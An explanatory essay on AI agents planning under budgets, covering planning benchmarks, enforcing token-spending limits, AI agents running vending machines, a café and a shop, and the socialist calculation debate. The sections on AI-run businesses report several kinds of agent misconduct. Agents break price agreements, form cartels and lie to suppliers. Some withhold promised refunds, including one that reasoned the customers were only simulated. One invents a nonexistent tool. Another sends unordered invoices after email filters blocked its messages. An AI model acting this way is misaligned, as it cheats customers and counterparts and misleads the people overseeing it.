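Early language models struggled with PlanBench, a set of small planning puzzles about stacking blocks and moving goods, and the first agent tested on TravelPlanner met every requirement in only 0.6% of tasks. These scores are now out of date. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench tasks without special help.

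Corrêa and colleagues used much harder puzzles, some with up to 477 blocks, while PlanBench's have at most five. They created 360 new tasks of eight kinds and used a checker to verify every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program and none for GPT-3.5. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. It recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle without their names, so its training may have helped with those, but it also did nearly as well as before on the other four.

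Gemini solved more tasks than the conventional program overall, but it led in only four of the eight kinds of task and trailed in the other four. It also needs far more computing power than conventional programs, which run on one processor and typically finish within seconds. More importantly for budgets, the test counted any valid plan as a success, whatever its length. Corrêa and colleagues did not test planning with numerical quantities such as money and fuel, which they describe as an open challenge.

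Models do worse on travel and shopping tasks, which involve money. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plan trips minute by minute and fill shopping carts within a budget, using coupons where these lowered the total. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, got 35.0% of the trips completely right and averaged 44.6% over trips and shopping. With partial credit, it scored 85.8 out of 100 on the trips.

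The two scores differ so much because a single failure can make a plan unusable. If a trip has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also studied 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. The model most often failed to fit the parts of a plan together, for example by scheduling overlapping activities or choosing a combination of coupons that was not the cheapest. In other cases, an agent may try to book flights for four people when only two seats are left, or record a ¥100 price as ¥150 in the plan. The wrong price has the same effect as the bakery's wrong stock record, but the agent introduced this error itself.

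*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 533 possible trips and 267 impossible ones. A third of the impossible trips had a budget below the lowest possible cost, and the rest required a flight, hotel or other item that did not exist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave the correct reason for refusing 97.0% of the impossible trips, but produced a fully correct plan for only 46.2% of the possible ones. The median for the 15 models was 6.6%.

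GPT-5.6's main problem was travellers' unstated needs, such as facilities for a disabled guest, which it failed to meet in 53.7% of the tasks that had them. It passed each of the other checks, including the budget check, at least 86.7% of the time. A plan that is 25% over budget gets a budget score of 0.37, and one that is 50% over gets 0.14, but a plan that goes even 1% over is not fully correct. Budgets are a larger obstacle for weaker agents. *HiMAP-Travel* attributes 45% of a simple agent's failures on TravelPlanner to the budget.

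Models often fail to produce feasible plans even with perfect information. In *WorldTravel* (2026), which has 150 trips with an average of more than 15 interacting constraints, the best of ten models produced a feasible plan 32.67% of the time. When models received all the facts they needed, feasibility reached only 36.67% on the tasks with the most closely linked constraints. Feasibility dropped sharply beyond about ten constraints.

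Qi and colleagues invented their flights and hotels so that every record would be consistent and every plan could be checked. A real booking site would add further difficulties, such as another customer taking the last room while the agent is still planning.

### The cost of the planner

A plan may also leave out what it costs to run the AI system. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent may also pay for searches and other tools. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, define the total as

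total cost = cost of tokens + Σ (calls to each tool × price per call)

If a pricing agent raises a bread shop's profit by $2 a day but costs $3 a day to run, the shop loses $1 a day by using it, even though the agent's prices are better.

An AI agent's token use is hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use orders of magnitude more tokens than chat does, mostly for text they read rather than write. When the researchers asked agents to predict their own token use before starting, the predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use.

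Companies have had the same difficulty. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software executive whose agent ran up a $1,000 bill in one weekend. Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget by April, according to *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley’s Biggest Spenders* (PYMNTS, 2026), and its chief operating officer said he could not yet link the spending to more useful features for customers. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee.

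### Telling an agent what it has left

An agent can plan around a budget only if it knows how much remains. After each tool result, Liu and colleagues added a short note giving the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that require web research.

| Limit for each tool | Told its remaining budget? | Correct answers | Cost per question |
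|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 100 calls | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 calls | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

With the note and 10 calls, the agent did about as well as it did with 100 calls and no note, at 31.3% lower cost. But when the limit was 10 calls both with and without the note, the note raised spending as well as accuracy, so it seems to have helped the agent use its allowance rather than economise. Without the note, an agent allowed 100 searches made about 14 on average, often because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. The gains in accuracy are small and the three repeated runs varied by about a percentage point, but accuracy also rose for two other models and on two other sets of questions.

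How an agent saves depends on what its budget counts. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents with either a limited number of steps or a limited number of calls to other software. An agent with limited steps can use fewer of them by packing many calls into one step, but this saves no money if each call is charged for. A developer who wants to limit the bill should therefore set the budget in whatever unit the supplier charges for.

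Agents are worse at judging how much more they will need. Lin and colleagues recorded five leading models working without a budget limit on puzzles, web research, software repairs and the simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to each of its turns and asked the same model either to give a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. All five models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

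Even these late warnings could save money. Stopping each run at the model's first prediction that the task was impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have stopped some runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 of them fail. If early stopping halves the cost of the failures but loses three successes, it saves $20, which is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about $7. This calculation leaves out the cost of querying the model at every turn, which Lin and colleagues kept separate from the cost of the task.

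Training improved some of these judgements more than others. A small model's accuracy at predicting whether it would finish a puzzle rose from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training, the ranges it predicted for cost still contained the actual cost only 47% of the time.

### Limits in prompts and limits in software

A developer can write a spending limit into an agent's instructions or have software block any payment above it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't block it. If an agent that controls a real shop's bank account follows its spending limit on 99% of purchases, it has about an 87% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in 200 purchases.

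An agent's spending has to go through the software that checks the budget, because an agent that decides when to call the checker can skip the call. The software can also act too late. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that the number of tokens a model call will use is unknown until the call has finished. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, tested a gateway that relays agents' calls to language models. The gateway records the cost of each call only afterwards, so it can refuse only the next one. If an agent has spent $9.90 of a $10 budget and its next call costs 50 cents, the gateway lets the call through and the total reaches $10.40. If ten agents share the budget and all make such a call at once, the total reaches $14.90.

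To stay within a budget, a program can set aside the largest possible cost before each call and return whatever is left over. *Token Budgets* describes a program that estimates this cost from the length of the full request and refuses any call that might exceed the budget. The estimate has to be high enough, and a simpler version of the program set aside too little for requests that included tool descriptions.

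Enforcement adds little running time or expense. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) turned an airline's and a retailer's rules on bookings, refunds and payments into automatic checks. The checks changed average running time by less than 7% and the average cost of model calls by less than 4%.

Blocking payments can also prevent useful work. In *APEX* (2026), a system that lets agents pay for online services, budget rules cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the software refused those that would exceed the limit. The saving does not show whether the refused requests were worth paying for. An agent that also knows its remaining budget can choose the most valuable requests first, instead of running out of money halfway through a task.

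A limit's effect also depends on what happens when someone reaches it. Employees at the advertising agency PMG have a daily AI limit of $50, and those who reach it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using other models, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. Managers can then correct a limit that was too low, but if employees learn that the limit always rises, they have little reason to economise. The economist János Kornai studied this problem as the soft budget constraint.

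## AI agents running businesses with real money

Since 2025, several companies have given AI agents a budget and told them to run a business at a profit. The agents have managed vending machines, a café, a shop and online services, and most have lost money. The main exception is a group of vending machines in Anthropic's offices, where people gave the agents a lot of help. The losses are a poor measure of the agents' skill, because some of these businesses might have failed under a human manager too.

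### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, the San Francisco company behind most of these tests, began with a simulation. In its Vending-Bench 2, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds and negotiates with suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

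Agents start with $500. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. That article is mainly about a competitive version of the test, so the figure may not be comparable with the other two. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times the highest of these averages. The estimate assumes earnings of about $206 a day for 302 days and is not a human player's score.

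Newer models don't always earn more. In *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' co-founder Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. He attributes this to Anthropic dropping a part of the training meant to teach business skills. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) found that the newer model took part in fewer price cartels, so better behaviour may explain some of the lower score.

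### Broken agreements

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, agents run neighbouring machines and can email one another. In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs tested Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited for the others to agree and then charged $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin on each bottle and undercut both rivals.

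TechFeed reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't reveal this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also falsely told suppliers that their competitors had offered better terms and ignored complaints that called for a refund. It finished with the most money, but these results can't show how much of its lead came from dishonesty.

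Earlier Claude models behaved in similar ways. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then didn't send it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

The scoring rewards agents for withholding refunds. Withholding a $3.50 refund raises the final balance by $3.50, just as saving that amount with a supplier would, whereas a real business would risk a disputed payment or a fine. In one run, Fable 5 justified skipping a payment in its written reasoning because the customers were part of a simulation, so it might treat real customers differently.

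### Vending machines in real offices

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, and the shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports combined sales of more than $14,000, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which it sold $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The same agent also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

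The agent later estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, compared with $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. A shop that had made such promises to the public could not have cancelled them so easily.

For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. New tools let it see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before each purchase.

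Anthropic also told the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considers this one of the most effective changes. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The business largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London.

Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic made another agent chief executive, with sales targets to enforce and authority over discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

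A refund can cost a shop more than the discount it replaces. If the shop buys a snack for $2 and sells it for $3, a 20% discount still leaves a profit of 40 cents, but refunding the full price after the customer has eaten the snack loses $2. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite its AI manager, which ran on the same model as the shop agent and shared many of its weaknesses.

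The results don't show what made the business profitable, because so much changed at once. The models, tools and instructions were new, and Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations with customers.

The system did much worse when its customers were journalists. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases. According to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the shop agent, which had $1,000 and a manager agent above it, ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

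A shop that negotiates by message is open to anyone who wants to try to ruin it. Most customers don't, but a few who do can wipe out the profit from many honest ones.

### A café in Stockholm

In spring 2026, Andon Labs put Gemini 3.1 Pro, under the name Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired the staff, ordered supplies and sent instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service, while human baristas served the customers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, puts the agent's budget at $21,000, while Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) puts it at 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000.

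The agent handled the opening well. It arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that the agent turned the lease into a prioritised list of tasks and hired two baristas.

The AI agent was much worse at ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that it also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

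Under Gemini, the café spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000, a loss of $6,000 before fixed costs. But by the time Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited in June, the balance had fallen by about $26,000, to 18,486 kronor. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, fixed costs account for more than three quarters of the drop. The agent's opening tasks included a $13,000 deposit, which would account for half of the drop if it came out of the agent's budget.

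By the time of that visit, Andon Labs had already replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. Gemini had been easy to manipulate. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, it explained how to get a barista to apply it. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate, and the café's results before fixed costs improved modestly. It also refused to give a free item to someone who claimed to have 17,000 followers and offered to promote the café to them. Petersson thinks giving the item away might have been a good investment.

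The improvement doesn't measure the difference between the two models, because Gemini ran the café during its launch, when newspaper coverage brought unusual attention and demand, while GPT-5.5 took over a business that was already running. Switching between the models at random would have made the comparison fairer, although each would still have inherited the other's stock.

The café was still not profitable in November 2026. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue on many days. Ten customers spending $6 each would bring in $60, which would not pay a barista for the day even if the coffee and the AI cost nothing.

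### A shop in San Francisco

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which has run on several Claude models in turn. The agent had $100,000, a payment card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods, set the prices, held about 20 job interviews by video call and scheduled the shifts.

Andon Labs kept some of the responsibility. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the company signed the lease, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Software compares the agent's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company to any breach.

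The table shows the shop's results up to 22 June, using Petersson's figures for revenue and AI costs and the monthly rent of $7,500. By then the shop had made 512 sales, about six a day.

| | Total | Per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17,194 | $34 |
| Cost of running the AI | $15,744 | $31 |
| Rent since opening | About $20,500 | $40 |

Even with free goods and unpaid staff, the shop would have lost about $19,000. If the goods cost half their sale price, the shop would have needed about 26 sales a day to cover the rent and the AI. The AI cost about $190 per day the shop was open, while a human manager at $30 an hour would cost $240 for an eight-hour day. A human manager with the same six sales a day would therefore have lost money too, though a better manager might have attracted more customers.

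Later reports of the shop's finances are hard to reconcile. In September, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported revenue and AI costs of about $20,000 each and a remaining budget of just over $60,000. These figures may have been out of date, because the balance was $66,612 in June and the shop should have paid at least $15,000 in rent since then. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop lost $62,000, though this may be the amount it had left.

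### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a shorter test in which seven leading models each tried to start a business from nothing. Each agent had 72 hours, $300 in a bank account, a Mac computer, web browsing tools, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. The instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

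None of the agents found a paying customer. The only income was $5 that an agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together, the agents spent about $360 of their $2,100. The computing cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent, which was more than each agent's budget.

The agents sent 2,797 emails. Grok collected the addresses of job seekers from an online forum and offered to rewrite their résumés, and one of them complained of getting about three emails a day. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent people free reviews of their software. When email services began to limit or block its messages, it sent invoices instead, because Stripe would deliver those. It sent 50, totaling $12,350, for further work that nobody had ordered. Grok sent invoices for another $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices.

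If even one recipient had paid, Qwen would have had the highest revenue of the seven and would have won a contest judged only by income, even though it behaved the worst.

Other agents did very little. Meta's Muse, for example, sat idle for more than 40 hours in a row. Three days is a short time to start a business, and a person with $300 and no customers might well earn nothing either.

### Trading contests

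An agent that trades doesn't need to find customers, because it can immediately buy and sell at market prices. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models received market data but no news, and traded for just over two weeks without human help. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model gained about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and GPT-5 lost the most.

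Luck could easily explain Qwen's win. The six returns averaged about −28%, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, so Qwen finished roughly 1.4 standard deviations above the average. The best of six equally skilled traders with normally distributed results would finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the average by chance. The models also traded with borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses.

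In the next season, the models traded US shares, and an experimental version of xAI's Grok won. Because both the market and the winner changed, the two seasons give little evidence that any model has lasting skill as a trader.

### Judgement, memory, honesty and demand

Some of the agents' losses came from poor judgement. The San Francisco shop charged $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25, a mistake a quick search would have revealed. Project Vend's second phase suggests that a fixed procedure, such as checking the usual price before setting one, can prevent many such errors.

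Apparent poor judgement can also be a failure of memory, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Landymore quotes an Andon Labs employee who explained that the café's agent has no memory of placing an order once that order drops out of this text. The agent also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

Luna, an AI agent running a business in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs prompted it to search for the policy. A more capable model might still have such problems if it doesn't see the relevant record, but requiring it to consult a stock database or a calendar might prevent them.

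In one of Andon Labs' office tests, an agent running on GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and invented further details when an employee questioned it. Andon Labs finds it hard to tell deception from error or forgetfulness in such cases.

Qwen's invoices are a clearer example because its written reasoning includes a discussion of whether they were too aggressive, followed by a justification for sending them. A spending limit would not have stopped the invoices, since they request payment rather than spend money. To stop them, someone would have had to check whether the customer had ordered the work.

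The agents' decisions may have contributed to weak demand, although it is the hardest problem to blame on them. When Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited the café, most of the menu was unavailable, and the agent had not ordered any cinnamon buns. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close.

GPT-5.5 also concluded that the café's opening hours were the best possible because there were no sales outside them. But the café had never opened at other times, so only a trial of different hours could show whether anyone would come. Similarly, the bread shop that stocks 20 loaves and sells them all can't tell from its sales whether it could have sold more.

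### Weighing the evidence

The evidence covers only one café and one shop, and nobody ran a similar business near either of them with a human manager for comparison. Poor results could therefore reflect a bad location rather than bad decisions by the agent.

Andon Labs has tried to make some of its results repeatable by copying a real business's records at a chosen moment and simulating what happens next. After a radio station run by Gemini played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request, the company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. With only 25 trials, a model that never played the song could still have up to about an 11% chance of playing it on any given request. This method works for single decisions, but it can't show whether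 a different model would have made the café profitable, because the customers are simulated after the records are copied.

The organisers also have an interest in the results, since Anthropic sells the models it tests and Andon Labs benefits from publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing the company behind it. These interests probably mean that odd incidents, such as the 120 eggs, get more coverage than days of competent ordering. They don't necessarily make the reported profits too high, because failures attract attention too.

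These businesses provide only a weak test of Vending-Bench. A good simulator should rank models in the same order as reality, but no group of models has run the same real business under similar conditions. For vending machines, the simulated and real results are at least consistent, since recent Claude models have made money in both. The café and the shop lost money, but unlike the simulated machine, they had to pay for staff and premises.

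The second phase of Project Vend is the best published example of a profitable business run by an agent. Petersson says that running vending machines went from a struggle to workable in about six months, and that Andon Labs eventually moved on to the café because vending machines had become too easy. However, Anthropic published a chart of profits without a breakdown of the cost of running the models or the time people spent helping. If a vending machine made $100 a week before those costs, five hours of help at $20 an hour would use up the entire profit.

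## How economic planners received feedback

When the Stockholm café lost money, its accounts showed that customers had paid less for the food and coffee than the ingredients, rent and wages had cost. Nobody could make that comparison without prices for ingredients, space and labor. In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy, in which the state owns every factory and mine, would lack such prices. Economists debated for decades whether he was right and how else planners could learn whether their plans worked.

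### Mises's argument

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Under socialism, the community owns all the goods used in production, such as machines, coal and land, and nobody can buy or sell them.
2. Prices come from exchange, so goods that never change hands have no prices.
3. Any large project uses many of these goods. To add up its cost, planners must express tonnes of steel and hours of labour in one unit, and only money prices can do that.
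4. Without a total cost, planners can't tell a cheap way of producing something from an expensive one.

The argument doesn't cover consumer goods. People could still swap their rations, and if they traded one cigar for five cigarettes, planners would learn how much people valued one relative to the other. Planners could also decide they wanted 1,000 hectolitres of wine more than 500 of oil, but they wouldn't know which way of making the wine took the least away from everything else.

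One of Mises's examples is a new railway. Suppose the northern route needs 10,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of labour, while the southern route needs 6,000 tonnes and 3 million hours. The northern route uses 4,000 more tonnes of steel and saves a million hours, so it is cheaper if a tonne of steel is worth less than 250 hours of labour. In a market economy, a builder can check this by looking up the prices of steel and labour.

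Even after building the railway, planners would see the trains running but wouldn't know whether the other route would have cost less. Mises concluded that they couldn't judge a change before or after making it.

Some socialists proposed valuing products by the hours of labour needed to make them. Mises objected with an example of two products. The first takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, and the second takes nine hours and one unit. If each unit of the material takes an hour to produce, both products require ten hours of labour in total. But the first uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce.

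The second step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. Departments of a large company charge one another for supplies, so perhaps state enterprises could too. Mises replied that a company bases those charges on outside market prices, and that a state coal enterprise and a state iron enterprise can't form a real price unless each owns what it trades. He gave little proof of this. He also conceded that planners could in principle manage an economy where nothing ever changed, by keeping the methods it had inherited from the market.

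### Lange's rule for setting prices

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought planners could find the missing prices by trial and error. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936) proposed that a planning board announce a price for each means of production. Managers would treat these prices as fixed and choose the cheapest methods. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower that of anything in surplus.

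*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes the American economist Robert Heilbroner, who described the rule in terms of warehouse stocks. The board lowers the price if stocks pile up and raises it if they run down too fast.

Suppose that at a price of p roubles a tonne, factories want 100 − 2p tonnes of steel a month and mills produce 3p tonnes. The two amounts are equal at a price of 20, when both are 60 tonnes. The board doesn't know this, so it starts with a guess and applies the rule

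new price = old price + k × (demand − supply)

where k sets how strongly it reacts. In the table, a negative shortage is a surplus.

| Month | Price, k = 0.1 | Shortage | Price, k = 0.5 | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 23 | −15 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 26.75 | −33.75 |

With k = 0.1, the price closes half the remaining gap to 20 roubles each month. With k = 0.5, it overshoots 20 by more each month, even though it started only 2 roubles away. If it had started at 10, it would have jumped to 35, and the next correction would have taken it below zero.

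Each month's error is 1 − 5k times the previous one, so the price settles only if k is between 0 and 0.4. With k = 0.2, the price would reach 20 in one step. But the 5 is the combined response of factories and mills to a one-rouble change in price. The board would have to learn that number by experiment for every good, and the price of steel also affects the demand for coal.

Slow correction has a drawback too. With k = 0.1, the monthly shortages add up to 100 tonnes as the price approaches 20, and that steel has to come out of the warehouse or some factories go without. At a price of 20, the stock stops falling but doesn't recover. If the board keeps raising the price until the warehouse is full again, it will push the price past 20.

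In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange acknowledged that he had simply assumed the prices would settle. He added that real markets may not settle either, and gave business cycles as an example. He now preferred to solve the equations on a computer, which he expected to take less than a second. He still saw a use for markets in solving problems too large for any computer and in checking forecasts of consumer demand against actual sales.

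Lange took a long time to publish this answer. According to *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (Kowalik, 1987), he promised in 1940 to reply that autumn to a critical article by Friedrich Hayek, but never did. In 1945 he declined to revise his original study because his views had changed too much. The 1967 essay deals mainly with how to solve the equations, whereas much of Hayek's article was about where the numbers in them would come from.

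### Hayek's objections

In a 1940 article later reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*, Hayek granted that trial and error could find the right prices if conditions stayed constant, but thought a planning board would be too slow in an economy that kept changing. Managers would have to report shortages, officials would have to verify the reports and resolve contradictions between them, and everyone would then have to learn the new prices.

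Suppose the demand for steel grows by 10 tonnes a month, so that the right price rises by 2 roubles a month. With k = 0.1, the board's price ends up 4 roubles too low every month, which leaves a permanent shortage of 20 tonnes. Even k = 0.2, which was ideal when demand was constant, leaves the price 2 roubles too low and a shortage of 10 tonnes. A steel mill that saw its orders growing could raise its price before it ran short. The board could do the same only if someone told it about the orders. Hayek didn't measure how much faster markets adjust, and called the size of the difference a matter of practical judgement.

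The rule also works only for goods that are alike. Shipyards and builders mostly work to order, so the board would have no stock of identical ships to watch and would have to examine the calculations behind each contract. Even for a standard good such as coal, an official price would ignore many differences in quality, time and place. If a flood closes the railway to a town, a merchant might bring coal by road at a cost of 26 roubles a tonne and sell it there for 30. At a national price of 20, nobody could recover that cost.

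The number of prices makes frequent revision difficult. The economist Yuri Maltsev, a hostile critic of Soviet planning who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote in his foreword to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. Reviewing each price once a year would mean about 88,000 decisions every working day.

Hayek's deepest objection was that some of the knowledge planners need doesn't exist yet. Lange treated production costs as known, but people have to discover the cheapest method, and the person who finds it often doesn't run an existing factory. In a market, that person can start a business and undercut everyone else. Under official prices, they must convince the board that the method is cheaper before they can show that it is. A more thorough questionnaire wouldn't help, because nobody knows whether the method works until someone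 tries it.

Large companies also make inventors persuade a committee, but an inventor rejected by one company can take the idea to another or raise money to try it alone.

Hayek also asked how the board would judge its managers. An audit of what a manager spent isn't enough, because the board needs to know whether the manager could have spent less. Hayek expected managers to choose whatever they could most easily defend afterwards.

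### Kantorovich's valuations

Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate values for machines and materials without a market. In the late 1930s, he worked on how a Soviet plywood trust should divide different kinds of timber among its machines, and his method grew into linear programming. He later called the shadow prices it produces *objectively determined valuations*.

Suppose two factories make parts for knives, and each knife needs one handle and one blade. In a day, the eastern factory can make 60 handles or 30 blades, and the western one can make 30 of either. If each factory makes complete knives by itself, they produce 20 and 15 knives, or 35 in total. The best plan is for the western factory to make only blades, while the eastern one spends two thirds of the day on handles and the rest on blades. Together they then make 40 of each part, enough for 40 knives.

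In this plan, a handle is worth a third of a knife and a blade two thirds. The western manager can tell from these values, without knowing anything about the eastern factory, that a day spent making blades is worth 20 knives and one spent making handles only 10. An extra day's work at either factory is worth 20 knives, so planners can tell whether a repair that gains a day is worth the knives given up for it.

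The valuations put handles, blades and factory time in a common unit, although nobody has traded anything. This answers the third step of Mises's argument for a problem of this size.

Even with valuations, someone still has to tell the eastern factory's manager how to divide the day between handles and blades. A day spent on either is worth 20 knives, so the manager has no reason to prefer one to the other. But if the factory makes only handles, the country gets 60 handles and 30 blades, enough for only 30 knives.

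The calculation takes the goal, the possible methods and the output rates as given. In Lange's procedure for a whole economy, planners choose a goal, such as maximizing growth in national income, then list the limits and calculate future shadow prices. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that once planners have all this information, the remaining problem is "purely one of logic".

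Planners have to get the output rates from the factories. If the eastern manager reports a capacity of 50 handles a day instead of 60, output under the best plan falls to an average of 37.5 knives a day. The factory can then meet its target with time to spare, and planners can't detect the unreported capacity from the calculation.

### What output targets rewarded

Soviet planners relied mainly on output targets and on *material balances*, tables that compared the expected supply of a good with its planned uses. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), a blog, reports that an annual plan had balances for fewer than 30,000 of about 12 million goods. Planners left out the rest or included them in broader groups. A target for men's footwear could therefore produce too many casual shoes and too few work boots.

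Suppose a factory has enough labour to make either 100 pairs of casual shoes or 60 pairs of work boots, and its target is 100 pairs of footwear. It can reach the target only by making no boots.

Soviet industrial targets were usually set in roubles, at official prices, which created a different problem. A clothing factory could reach a target of 100,000 roubles by making 1,000 plain coats at 100 roubles each, or 770 fancier ones at 130. If the fancier coats took less effort per rouble, the factory could meet its plan more easily by making them, and the country would get 230 fewer coats.

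Such targets give managers a reason to want high prices. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research on Stalin-era records that became available after 1991, reports that producers constantly pushed for higher prices, contrary to the older view of Soviet firms. The survey also mentions other reasons for managers to want money, so targets may explain only part of this behavior.

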